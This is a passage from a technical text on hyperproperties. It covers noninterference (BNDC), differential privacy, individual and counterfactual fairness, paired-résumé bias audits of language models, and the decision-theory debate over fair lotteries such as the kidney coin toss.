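| Depends only on the trace set | LTL: every request gets a response | HyperLTL: observational determinism |
| Can depend on the tree | CTL\*: from every reachable state, some path leads home | HyperCTL\*: outputs may depend on the schedule but not on the secret |

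A logic can describe where paths branch without being able to relate several paths, and the reverse is also possible. CTL\* can describe branching but cannot express observational determinism. Although HyperLTL can relate several traces, it cannot express the requirement about getting home, because waiting rooms A and B have the same traces and only A satisfies the requirement.

The scheduler requirement needs both abilities. HyperLTL cannot express it because the free and committed systems have the same traces. CTL\* cannot express it either, which we can show by adding "P1 next" to the starting label of every system in the merging argument. The requirement then means that all paths from the start have the same outputs. Each Kᵢ satisfies this, but M does not.

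### Running beside every possible secret process

Another way to make secrecy depend on branching is to use bisimulation instead of traces to compare what the public sees with and without secret activity. Focardi and Gorrieri (2001) do this in *Classification of Security Properties* for systems where each step is labelled as a public action, a secret action, or an internal action that no outsider can observe. Two processes can take matching actions together, and the joint step counts as internal.

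Their condition, *bisimulation-based nondeducibility on compositions* (BNDC), requires of a system E that

E/H ≈ (E | Π) \ H for every secret-level process Π.

On the left, E/H is the system with its secret actions hidden, so that they become internal steps it can take freely. On the right, E runs beside a partner Π that has only secret and internal actions, and E can take a secret action only together with Π. The sign ≈ means weak bisimilarity, which works like ordinary bisimilarity except that a system may take extra internal steps when it matches a step of the other. So the system must look the same to a public observer whatever secret-level process runs beside it.

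Focardi and Gorrieri's access monitor, which handles requests to read and write files, shows what the condition can detect. In the clinic version, the machine prints a bill whenever the front desk asks for one, but a doctor can send a secret "stop" command, after which the machine does nothing.

The command adds no new finite public trace. With or without it, the desk can see no bills, one bill, two bills, and so on. The trace-based version of the condition therefore accepts the machine. (Infinite traces could show a difference, as with the coffee machines.)

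The machine fails BNDC. When the command is hidden, the machine can take an internal step to a state where no bill will ever come. It has no such state when it runs with a partner that never sends the command. The machine leaks information because anyone at a desk that receives a bill can tell that nobody has stopped the machine yet.

Focardi and Gorrieri built a working channel from even this small amount of information. They used three access monitors that a secret-level user can block. To send a bit, the secret-level program leaves monitor 0 or monitor 1 unblocked, and the public-level receiver finds out which one responds. The third monitor helps keep the sender and receiver in step, as do signals from the public level to the secret level, which secrecy rules allow. After some random output at the start, the channel transmits every bit correctly.

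Besides bisimulation, they considered detecting blocked systems with testing equivalence, which takes account of the actions that a system may refuse after a trace. It detected the stop command in the access monitor. But when they added an invisible backup routine that could repeat forever, the monitor passed with the command still there. This happened because testing equivalence no longer detects refusals once a system can take internal steps without end.

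### Why every partner matters, and what that costs

When processes are compared by their traces, comparing E with all secret actions blocked to E with all secret actions hidden makes it unnecessary to check each partner. The public traces of E with secret actions blocked are a subset of those of E with any partner, which are a subset of those of E with secret actions hidden. If blocking and hiding give the same public traces, every partner must give them too.

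With bisimulation, a partner in between can make a difference. In one of Focardi and Gorrieri's examples, a system chooses among three courses at its first public action:

- take one public action and stop,
- take three public actions and stop, or
- take three public actions, but wait for a secret command before the second and again before the third.

The last course stops after one action, like the first, if no commands arrive, and takes three actions, like the second, if both arrive. So blocking the commands and hiding them give bisimilar systems. But a partner that sends one command and then leaves makes the system stop after two public actions, which was impossible before and which a check without partners would miss.

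For a single partner, algorithms can decide weak bisimilarity of finite systems in polynomial time, while trace equivalence is PSPACE-complete, so comparing trees is easier here than comparing trace sets. There are infinitely many possible partners, but Focardi and Gorrieri cite a proof by Martinelli that the condition is decidable for finite-state systems. Martinelli also showed that two systems can each satisfy BNDC and violate it when combined, so an engineer cannot establish it for a large system by checking the parts.

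Focardi and Gorrieri therefore propose a stricter condition that can be checked without considering partners. At every reachable state, the system with its secret actions blocked must be weakly bisimilar to the system with them hidden. This condition guarantees BNDC, and checking a system with n states takes n comparisons. The condition still holds when systems that satisfy it are combined, so parts can be checked separately, which avoids much of the growth in states that comes from running them in parallel.

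*Noninterference Analysis of Reversible Systems* (2023) states that the stricter condition is equivalent to requiring BNDC at every reachable state. Focardi and Rossi, in *Information Flow Security in Dynamic Contexts*, propose this requirement for mobile programs, which may move to another computer mid-run and should be secure in whatever state they arrive. They also reduce it to a single equivalence check. The check rejects some systems that satisfy BNDC at the start, because they fail it at a later state. Focardi and Gorrieri prove that the two conditions coincide for systems whose public behaviour is deterministic and that cannot take internal steps forever. Later work still relies on such stricter conditions. For example, *Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* (2025) uses them in a model with probabilities.

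BNDC does not detect the leak in the free scheduler. Processes 2 and 3 can produce their outputs in either order whatever the secret bit is, and even if no partner supplies a bit, so the public views are bisimilar. But bisimulation only requires that a matching step exist, and a scheduler with access to the bit may never take that step.

Alvim, Andrés and colleagues make this objection to secrecy definitions based on trace equivalence, testing and bisimulation. These definitions all assume that the scheduler works for the system's benefit, which is usually unsafe to assume. Finkbeiner and Rabe's formula avoids the assumption by requiring all paths after the secret to agree, so it also rejects harmless coin tosses. Alvim and colleagues instead make the scheduler part of the specification, so that a modeller can state which schedulers are admissible.

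## Differential privacy and individual fairness: similar inputs, similar results

Noninterference would forbid a clinic from publishing how many of its patients have asthma. Differential privacy is a weaker requirement that lets each patient's record change the probability of any published result only slightly. Individual fairness similarly requires that loan applicants who differ only slightly have only slightly different chances of getting the loan.

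### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* sets the limit with a positive number ε (epsilon). Let M be a procedure that takes a database and produces an output partly at random. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

We can swap D and D′, so the limit applies in both directions. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.1. With ε = 0, the probabilities would have to be equal. Since we can turn any database into any other by changing one record at a time, every database would then give the same output probabilities, and the output would be useless.

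*HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) gives the example of randomized response, a survey method for embarrassing questions. Suppose the clinic asks its patients whether they skipped any medication last week. Each patient tosses a coin in private.

1. On tails, the patient answers truthfully.
2. On heads, the patient tosses again and answers "yes" on heads and "no" on tails, whatever the truth is.

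A patient who skipped medication answers "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A patient who did not skip it answers "yes" with probability 1/4, since that takes two heads in a row. The larger probability is three times the smaller for both "yes" and "no", so the survey is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The ratio limits how much anyone can learn from an answer. If an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient skipped medication, the odds are 1 to 9. A "yes" triples them to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. The clinic can still estimate the share p of patients who skipped medication. The expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 30% "yes" answers suggest that p is about 10%.

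The protection weakens if a patient answers the same question again with fresh coins, because the ratios multiply. After five "yes" answers the ratio is 3⁵ = 243, and the insurer's 10% has become 96%. The limit therefore has to cover everything the system ever outputs about a patient, taken together.

### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose a limit of the same kind for decisions about people. (In temporal logic, "fairness" usually means something else, namely that a system does not ignore any process for ever.) Their decision rule M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes. A number d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task at hand. The rule satisfies *individual fairness* if, for every two people x and y,

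D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the distance between two distributions. One choice for D is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes. When the outcome is yes or no, this is simply the difference between the two chances of a yes, as *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018) spells out.

Suppose a bank measures the distance between two applicants as the difference in their credit scores divided by 200, with a maximum of 1. Applicants with scores of 705 and 695 are then 0.05 apart, so their chances may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

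| Rule | Chance with 705 | Chance with 695 | Difference | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve at 700 or above | 100% | 0% | 1 | no |
| Chance rises evenly from 0% at 600 to 100% at 800 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.05 | yes |
| Refuse everybody | 0% | 0% | 0 | yes |

The first rule, a kind that banks often use, fails because a difference of ten points decides the outcome. Any deterministic rule fails in the same way unless it treats everybody the same or the people on either side of its cut-off are at a distance of 1 from each other.

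As the third rule shows, a rule can satisfy the definition without being sensible. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the bank choose whichever rule within the limit minimizes its expected loss. With a finite number of people and outcomes, this is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently.

### What the two definitions share

Dwork and colleagues point out that differential privacy is a special case of their condition, with databases in place of people.

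| | Differential privacy | Individual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a database | a person |
| Output | a published result | a decision |
| Distance between inputs | ε times the number of records that differ | how different two people are for the task |
| Distance between output distributions | logarithm of the largest ratio of probabilities | statistical distance, or the same logarithm |

The choice between differences and ratios matters for rare outcomes. Suppose the clinic picks one of its 1,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's whole record. Changing one record shifts the output distribution by a statistical distance of at most 1/1,000, even though the procedure always exposes somebody. A bound on the ratio of probabilities rules out this procedure, because a record that is in only one of the two databases has a positive probability under that database and zero under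 the other.

Under both definitions, a procedure within the limit stays within it after any further step that uses only its output, such as rounding a published figure. A further step that also uses the original record may exceed the limit.

### Why the set of traces is not enough

If each trace of the survey records only the truth and the answer, there are four possible traces, because patients can answer "yes" or "no" whether or not they skipped medication. If we replace the coins with a device that makes the patient answer truthfully 99% of the time, the same four traces are possible, but the ratio becomes 99.

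By the swap test, no hyperproperty over these labels can express differential privacy with ε = ln 3. The loan rule has the same problem, because an applicant with a 52.5% chance of approval and one with a 5% chance can each be approved or refused. As with probabilistic noninterference, the model has to include the odds, and the requirement then concerns the probability distribution over traces. The order of events does not matter here, since the probabilities would be the same if patients tossed both coins before hearing the question.

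A *probabilistic hyperlogic* can state such comparisons. The standard temporal logic for systems with probabilities, PCTL, can limit the probability of an event, but it follows one path at a time and cannot compare the probabilities from two different starts. HyperPCTL, the logic that Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour introduced, adds names for states. With σ and σ′ for two states, and labels for the truth only where the survey starts, one half of the survey's requirement is

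∀σ. ∀σ′. (skipped_σ ∧ honoured_σ′) → P(F yes_σ) ≤ 3 · P(F yes_σ′)

Here "honoured" marks a patient who took all the medication, and P(F yes_σ) is the probability of eventually reaching a "yes" from σ. Both sides equal 3/4, so the survey just meets the limit. The other half does the same for "no". The bank's rule has a similar form, with a difference in place of the ratio:

∀σ. ∀σ′. close(σ, σ′) → P(F approved_σ) − P(F approved_σ′) ≤ 0.05

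where close(σ, σ′) stands for a description of applicants whose scores differ by 10 points.

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour check such formulas by self-composition, with one copy for each named state and independent coin tosses in each copy. For a fixed formula, the running time is polynomial in the size of the system.

This version of the logic requires every choice to have a known probability, so it can't model a scheduler whose behavior is unknown. Finkbeiner describes PHL, an extension of HyperLTL that covers systems with both probabilistic and nondeterministic choices. He also cautions that no specification language yet provides a unifying theory for all notions of privacy and fairness being studied.

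### What a finite number of runs can show

The calculation above requires a model with all its probabilities, but often an auditor can only run the system and count. Suppose the auditor simulates 100 patients who skipped medication and gets 90 "yes" answers. The correct survey gives 75 on average, and it gives 90 or more about once in 7,000 such tests. That is strong evidence that something is wrong with the coins, but not proof, because fair coins can produce any sequence of answers. By contrast, two conflicting runs are enough to prove that a system violates observational determinism.

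*Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) statistically checks formulas of HyperPCTL\*, a related logic, on sampled traces. Sampling more traces makes a wrong verdict less likely but does not rule it out.

*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) argues that no method based on sampling can guarantee individual fairness for every pair of people. A bank might treat two similar applicants very differently, and an auditor might never sample that pair. The paper therefore proposes a weaker guarantee.

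### Counterfactual fairness

Individual fairness compares two people. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) instead compares a person with the same person in a world where a protected attribute, such as race, is different. A rule is *counterfactually fair* if the person's chances of each decision are the same in both worlds.

One example is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of a certain group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and let U be how aggressive a driver is. The preference for red is X = A + U. The insurer can see A and X but not U. Suppose a driver has A = 1 and X = 3.

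1. Infer the hidden background from the record: U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Change A to 0 and keep U at 2.
3. Recalculate what depends on A: X = 0 + 2 = 2.

Suppose a driver in group A = 1 has X = 3, but would have X = 2 in a world where A = 0. An insurer that charges 100 dollars times X would charge this driver 300 dollars in the actual world and 200 in the other, so its rule is unfair. A price of 100 dollars times (X − A) is 200 dollars in both worlds. Only the fair rule uses group membership, so removing a protected attribute from the data can make a rule less fair.

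The second step is essential because isolating the effect of A requires holding fixed everything that A does not influence, including the background noise. If we instead compared the driver with somebody outside the group who also has X = 3, that person would have U = 3 and pay 300 dollars under the fair rule. The difference would reflect aggressive driving, not group membership.

We cannot learn how to do that from data alone. Suppose a lender approves exactly those applicants who have a job, and half the applicants in each of two groups, P and Q, have one. Each applicant meets one of two employers at random. In one version of the world, the first employer hires everyone and the second hires nobody. In the other, the first hires only members of P and the second only members of Q.

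If nobody records who met which employer, the two versions produce the same data, even in an experiment that could assign people to groups at random. In the first version, an applicant with a job would also have had it had they belonged to the other group, so the lender's rule is counterfactually fair. In the second version, that applicant would have been out of work, so the rule is unfair.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that many causal models fit the same data and that even experiments on every variable generally cannot show which is right. They advise treating the untestable parts as provisional conjectures. The causal model is part of the specification of counterfactual fairness, because the requirement has no definite meaning without it.

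The employers also show that adding probabilities to the traces is not always enough. However, if the label includes the background factors u, the requirement turns into an ordinary comparison of two traces:

∀π. ∀π′. (u_π ↔ u_π′) → G(decision_π ↔ decision_π′)

This is observational determinism with the background factors u as the public input and the protected attribute as the secret, so it is a 2-safety property. It is slightly stricter than the original definition, which compares probabilities over the values of u consistent with the person's record.

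Kusner and colleagues tested their approach by predicting first-year grades in a survey of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that a hidden variable, "knowledge", affects grades and test scores but does not depend on race or sex, and based their predictions on it. The table gives the typical prediction error.

| What the predictor uses | Error |
|---|---|
| Everything, including race and sex | 0.873 |
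| Test scores and earlier grades only | 0.894 |
| Inferred "knowledge" | 0.929 |
| What race and sex leave unexplained in scores and grades | 0.918 |

The last two predictors are counterfactually fair, but this makes their error somewhat larger. They are fair only if the assumed causal model is right, which the experiment does not test.

### Who decides what counts as similar

The main objection to individual fairness is that someone has to choose the measure d. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) argues that defining an agreed measure would require solving a hard problem of fairness. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity between people an "essentially contested construct" because people understand it differently in different contexts and parts of it are subjective. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) goes further, calling the principle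 of treating like cases alike empty until a substantive notion of fairness defines "alike".

An example from Dwork and colleagues shows how much can go wrong. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everybody else. The measure puts people with low scores far away from people with high scores. A lender who dislikes the minority can then show everyone with a low score an insulting advertisement. Similar people get the same treatment, so the lender is within the limit, but it has driven away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the rest. (Parity between groups, which the next section takes up, would forbid this.)

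Counterfactual fairness has a similar gap. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must choose which alternative worlds count as close to the actual one. They must decide, for example, whether an applicant would have grown up in the same neighbourhood and gone to the same school if she had been of another race. Differential privacy is less exposed to this problem because counting records is straightforward, but someone still has to decide what a record is. If a record is one clinic visit, the limit on privacy loss for a patient with ten visits is 10ε, not ε.

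Dwork and colleagues reply that institutions already use such measures. Lenders have credit scores, and some colleges combine grades with test results. They want these measures to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator or civil rights organization to typically supply them, so that lenders do not choose their own. They also allow adjustments, for example when a score fails to reflect the potential of people who had fewer opportunities.

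Another reply is to learn the measure from people. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes asking a fair-minded "human fairness arbiter" who is similar to whom. To limit the number of questions, the method measures distances from a few representative people and generalizes to new cases. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes related attempts, including one that collects judgments from several sources in a "fairness graph" and one that learns from human judgments about predictions of reoffending.

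These methods make the measure easier to obtain, but it would contain the arbiter's prejudices. The critics are right that the definition doesn't determine whether a bank should consider an applicant's postcode. The definition is still useful because it separates the question of which differences should matter from the question of whether the bank follows its own answer. An auditor can investigate the second question while people argue about the first.

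### Testing language models with paired résumés

Auditors can approximate a counterfactual comparison by sending two applications that differ only in a detail such as the name. Economists have long done this with real employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did it with 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real American job postings and wrote four pairs of résumés for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The résumés in each pair differed only in the name, one typical of White Americans and the other of Black Americans. The models output "yes" or "no" on whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

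GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs. The White-coded name got the only "yes" in 953 of these, and the Black-coded name in 443. White-coded names therefore got a "yes" in 510 more pairs, an advantage of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs.

To check whether this could be chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different answers. If neither group had an advantage, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favor either group. The test statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

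None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-coded names. Nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, although two of those results would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

These averages hide much of what happens to individuals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of these differences went in opposite directions and cancelled out. Kusner and colleagues warn that a rule can look fair on average while discriminating against half of the people and in favour of the other half.

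Gao and colleagues used a setting that they treat as making the models deterministic. If the models are deterministic, each pair with different answers proves on its own that the name changed the decision. But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, note that this setting does not guarantee identical answers to identical requests. Some differences may be noise, and sending the same résumé twice would show how many. Others may reflect the particular name rather than the group it suggests.

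Vohra and Ravikiran audited five models with 40,726 requests, using job applications, loan applications and emergency medicine cases. Again, only the names suggested a different race or gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. The two studies used mostly different models and different applications, so this result does not refute the gaps Gao and colleagues found.

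An earlier study of charitable aid found that models ranked one group 0.067 positions lower. With extra data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty of that size in hiring, but in lending and medicine they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively. They also found that being first on the list raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any they measured for race or gender.

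Changing the name is also only one way to change an applicant's race on paper. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and direction of the measured bias depended on the cue, so an auditor who tests only names may miss a bias that appears when dialect or an explicit statement reveals the same group.

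## Fair lotteries and fair averages

Individual fairness limits how differently a rule may treat two people who differ slightly. When two people have exactly equal claims and only one can get what both need, many people think the fair solution is to toss a coin. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond used this judgement to argue against the standard theory of rational choice, which gives every outcome a score and averages the scores.

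### One kidney and two patients

*Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) describes a hospital that has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal rights to it. Giving the kidney to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. But tossing a fair coin to decide seems better than simply giving it to either of them, because the patient who goes without will at least have had a chance.

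Suppose a utility function u gives each trace a number for how good it is, and the value of a policy is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. For the toss to be better than both direct awards, two inequalities would have to hold:

u(Ann) < ½ u(Ann) + ½ u(Bob)

u(Bob) < ½ u(Ann) + ½ u(Bob)

Adding them gives u(Ann) + u(Bob) < u(Ann) + u(Bob), which is impossible whatever the numbers are.

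The principle at issue is the *independence axiom*. Under this axiom, a person prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when they also prefer a mixture of p with any third lottery r to a mixture of q with r in the same proportions. To see how it conflicts with the preference for a toss, compare the three policies by how the coin lands:

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | Ann | Bob |
| Give it to Ann | Ann | Ann |
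| Give it to Bob | Bob | Bob |

The toss and the direct award to Ann have the same result on heads, so under the axiom only the result on tails matters. The toss can then be better than the award to Ann only if giving the kidney to Bob is better than giving it to Ann. By the same reasoning, the toss can be better than a direct award to Bob only if the reverse is true. These conditions cannot both hold, so the toss cannot be better than both direct awards.

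A hyperproperty, as a requirement on the trace set, can demand that each patient have some chance. The toss meets it with a trace for each patient, and a direct award fails it with only one. But a coin that favours Ann 99 times out of 100 has the same two traces as a fair one, so equal chances depend on the probabilities, as differential privacy does.

### Mixing two systems

Always choosing Ann and always choosing Bob both deny the patients equal chances, but an even mixture of the two policies provides them. A limit on an average cannot behave like this. If we run system S with probability α and system T otherwise, then for any quantity that each trace has on its own,

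average in the mixture = α · (average in S) + (1 − α) · (average in T).

The mixture's average lies between the averages of S and T, so if both exceed the limit, every mixture does too. If two systems break a requirement but some mixture of them meets it, the requirement is not a limit on the average of any such quantity.

*Group parity* requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Suppose one loan policy approves 60% of group P and 40% of group Q, and another approves 40% of P and 60% of Q. Neither policy satisfies parity, but if the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which policy to use, it approves 50% of each group and so satisfies parity.

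The number of applicants each toss covers matters. If a bank tosses once a year and uses the chosen policy for everybody, each applicant still has a 50% chance before the toss, but the bank's records will show a gap of about 20 points every year. If a trace covers a whole year, "the gap is at most 5 points" is a trace property, and this bank violates it every year.

Secrecy can also come from mixing programs that each leak the secret. Suppose one program outputs a secret bit h and another outputs its opposite, 1 − h. Anyone who sees the output and knows which program is running can work out h. But if a fair coin decides which program runs, the output is 1 with probability ½ whether h is 0 or 1, so it reveals nothing about h as long as the coin stays hidden.

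The trace sets alone show the effect in this example. Each program violates generalized noninterference, but a system that can run either one satisfies it, because every output is possible with every secret. A trace property cannot change this way, because a union of two trace sets satisfies it exactly when both sets do.

### Mean response time

Clarkson and Schneider's limit on mean response time looks similar to these requirements because it also concerns all runs together. If it applied to the mean within each run instead, it would be a trace property.

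The paper's formula for the limit takes the mean of the set of response times from all traces. Since a trace set contains no probabilities, the formula, read literally, doesn't account for how often slow runs occur. Suppose a service responds in 0.5 seconds, except that in one run out of 1,000 it takes 10 seconds. The set contains 0.5 and 10, so its mean is 5.25 seconds. Only weighting by probability lets the frequent fast runs offset the rare slow ones, which brings the mean down to about 0.51 seconds.

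With probabilities included, mean response time is an average of a quantity that each trace has on its own, even if runs contain different numbers of requests. The mean response time is at most one second exactly when the total waiting time in seconds minus the number of requests, averaged over runs, is at most zero. Mixing two services that are both too slow on average therefore always gives another that is too slow on average.

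This gives three grades of requirement:

| What settles it | Example | Effect of mixing two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Each trace on its own | No writing to the network after reading a file | The mixture meets it only if both systems do |
| An average over traces | Mean response time of at most one second | If both systems break it, so does the mixture |
| Only the distribution as a whole | Equal chances, group parity, a secret hidden by a coin | The mixture can meet it when both systems break it |

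Averages are still useful for the last grade. The probability that Ann gets the kidney is the average of a number that is 1 in traces where she gets it and 0 in the others. Equal chances require two limits on this average, at least ½ and at most ½. With enough averages we could describe the whole distribution. A requirement belongs in the last grade because no single limit on one average can express it.

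### Harsanyi's case against the toss

Diamond's case challenges a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Epstein and Segal (1992) summarize it in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, the theorem assumes that the preferences of each individual and of society satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. It concludes that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If independence does not apply to society's preferences, this argument for adding up utilities fails.

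Harsanyi's *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978) called the axioms "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions. Paul Samuelson had given perhaps the best reason for independence in 1952. Only one of the two results of a coin toss ever happens, and there is no reason why the other should affect its value. If the hospital's coin lands heads, Ann lives and Bob dies, just as if the hospital had chosen Ann. If it lands tails, the result is the same as if the hospital had chosen Bob, so it is hard to see what the toss has added in either case.

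Harsanyi also argued that even if randomness were valuable, artificial lotteries would be unnecessary, because accidents of birth and personal history already distribute advantages at random. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than the natural one. Few people think it would be morally better for society to redistribute everyone's genes at random through genetic engineering.

Another objection is that the tossing might never end. Once Ann has won, the hospital can give her the kidney or toss again. If a toss was better than a direct award before, it seems better now, and it will seem better again after the next toss, so nobody would ever get the kidney.

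### A consistent preference for the toss

Diamond's supporters reply that people with equal claims care about how the choice is made, and that independence makes this irrelevant. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have drawn lots, because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. Harsanyi could accept the concern about partiality, since a bribe or an act of favouritism is an event in a trace and can lower that trace's utility, so Diamond's argument has to rest on equal footing.

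To show that a preference for fair tosses can be consistent, Epstein and Segal replace independence with two other axioms about society's preferences:

- *Mixture symmetry*: if p and q are equally good, then ⅓ p with ⅔ q is as good as ⅔ p with ⅓ q.
- *Randomization preference*: if p and q are equally good for society, but one person prefers p and another prefers q, then an even mixture is better than either.

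They prove that these axioms, continuity, and respect for individual preferences all hold exactly when social welfare is a certain kind of quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One of the simplest is the product of two people's expected utilities. Suppose a patient's utility is 2 with the kidney and 1 without it.

| Policy | Ann | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | 2 | 1 | 2 |
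| Give it to Bob | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Toss once | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Toss, and toss again if Ann wins | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.19 |

The last row shows why the hospital need not keep tossing the coin. If it started afresh after Ann's win, it would compare 2 with 2.25 and toss again. Epstein and Segal instead evaluate each option together with the branch that did not happen. In that branch Bob got the kidney, so another toss now would give him a 75% chance overall and the product would fall, which means the hospital should give Ann the kidney. They reply similarly to the argument about nature's lottery, saying that if nature has already tossed the coin, another toss may make things worse.

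The same rule also limits how far society may compensate the loser. In another of their examples, two people toss a coin for good health, worth 10, and share two units of money. One unit is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss for health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected value of 7 and the product of the two is 49. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser 2, a product of 24. Giving the loser all the money would raise the product to 10 × 3 = 30. A government that recalculated then would abandon a plan that was better for both people before the toss. Some people will doubt that keeping to the plan is fairer to the loser.

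Epstein and Segal's model shows that Diamond's position is coherent. It doesn't refute Samuelson, because the hospital's decision after the toss depends on a branch that can no longer happen, and he thought such branches should not matter.

### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome offered a way to keep both the axiom and the coin toss. He argued that passing Bob over without a lottery treats him unfairly, and that this unfairness is part of the outcome. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the kidney without one" are then different outcomes. If the utility is 10 after a fair toss and 9 without one, whoever wins, an ordinary expected-utility calculation gives the toss an average of 10 and a direct award 9. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, works out a formal version in which the description of a social state includes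 procedural fairness, and shows that Diamond's criticism does not apply to the resulting welfare function.

Broome thinks a lottery gives each claim a kind of surrogate satisfaction, which can outweigh some unfairness in the final result. Lazenby (2014) objects that a lottery should count only when the results are equally fair. They agree about Ann and Bob, but if Ann's claim were slightly stronger, Broome could still favour a lottery, while Lazenby would give her the kidney.

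The main worry about Broome's reply is that it could make the axiom empty. Suppose a hospital prefers tosses on Mondays and direct awards on every other day, for no reason. We could describe "Ann gets the kidney after a Monday toss" as a separate outcome with a high utility, and the hospital would satisfy the axiom. If we may always describe outcomes more finely, no preference violates independence. A defender can answer that two outcomes count as different only if the difference gives somebody a good reason to prefer one of them. Unfair treatment gives such a reason, but the day of the week does not. This restores the axiom's content, but we must then decide what is fair before we can apply the axiom.

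Adding fairness to the outcome also adds facts about the distribution to the trace. A record can show that the hospital tossed a coin, but not that the coin was fair, because a coin weighted towards Ann can produce the same record. Whether the label "fair toss" is correct depends on the chances of results that did not occur. Broome's reply still averages utilities, but the utility of a trace now depends on how likely the other traces were.

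### Valuing what might have been

Bradley and Stefánsson accept that dependence openly. They find it also in the Allais paradox, a well-known problem for expected utility that involves only one person. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the prizes are:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| B | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| C | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
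| D | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

In experiments, people tend to prefer B to A but C to D. A and B have the same prize for tickets 35 to 100, as do C and D, and without those tickets A is identical to C and B to D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers B to A to prefer D to C. A common explanation for the usual choices is regret. Getting nothing under A is especially painful because B offered £2,400 for certain, whereas somebody who gets nothing under C would probably have got nothing under D too.

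Bradley and Stefánsson extend Richard Jeffrey's decision theory so that a person can value facts about what would have happened. The extended theory can represent both the wish for a fair toss and the wish to avoid regret. For example, Ann's getting the kidney can be better if Bob would have got it had the coin landed the other way.

Bradley and Stefánsson also separate two ideas that Samuelson's argument combines. *Ethical actualism* is the view that only what actually happens matters. *Separability*, their general name for principles like independence, means that the value of what would happen on heads does not depend on what would happen on tails. Neither implies the other. Expected utility requires both, and within Jeffrey's theory the two together are sufficient. Bradley and Stefánsson think that both place unreasonable demands on people's attitudes, so they conclude that rationality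 does not require maximizing expected utility. In a later article, they compare several theories on the kidney case and favour one in which utility depends on the chances themselves.

A more recent result suggests that a person can value what might have been and still satisfy the axioms. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) applies them to lists of potential outcomes, including what would have happened under other choices, rather than only to the realized outcome. On these lists, expected utility satisfies the usual axioms and the Allais paradox disappears. If we look only at realized outcomes, the same preferences can seem to change with the available options. Reducing these utilities to ordinary ones requires an additional axiom.

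Philosophers also disagree about whether chances can be fair or unfair. In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal disagrees with Diamond and most writers on the subject, arguing that fairness does not apply to the distribution of risks. By contrast, Spiekermann (2021) argues in *Good reasons for losers* that equal chances are not enough, and that we should also be able to tell the loser that things could easily have gone the other way. A draw that somebody secretly fixed a year ago might not meet this demand, even if neither patient had any reason to expect to lose.

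### Objectives for learning agents

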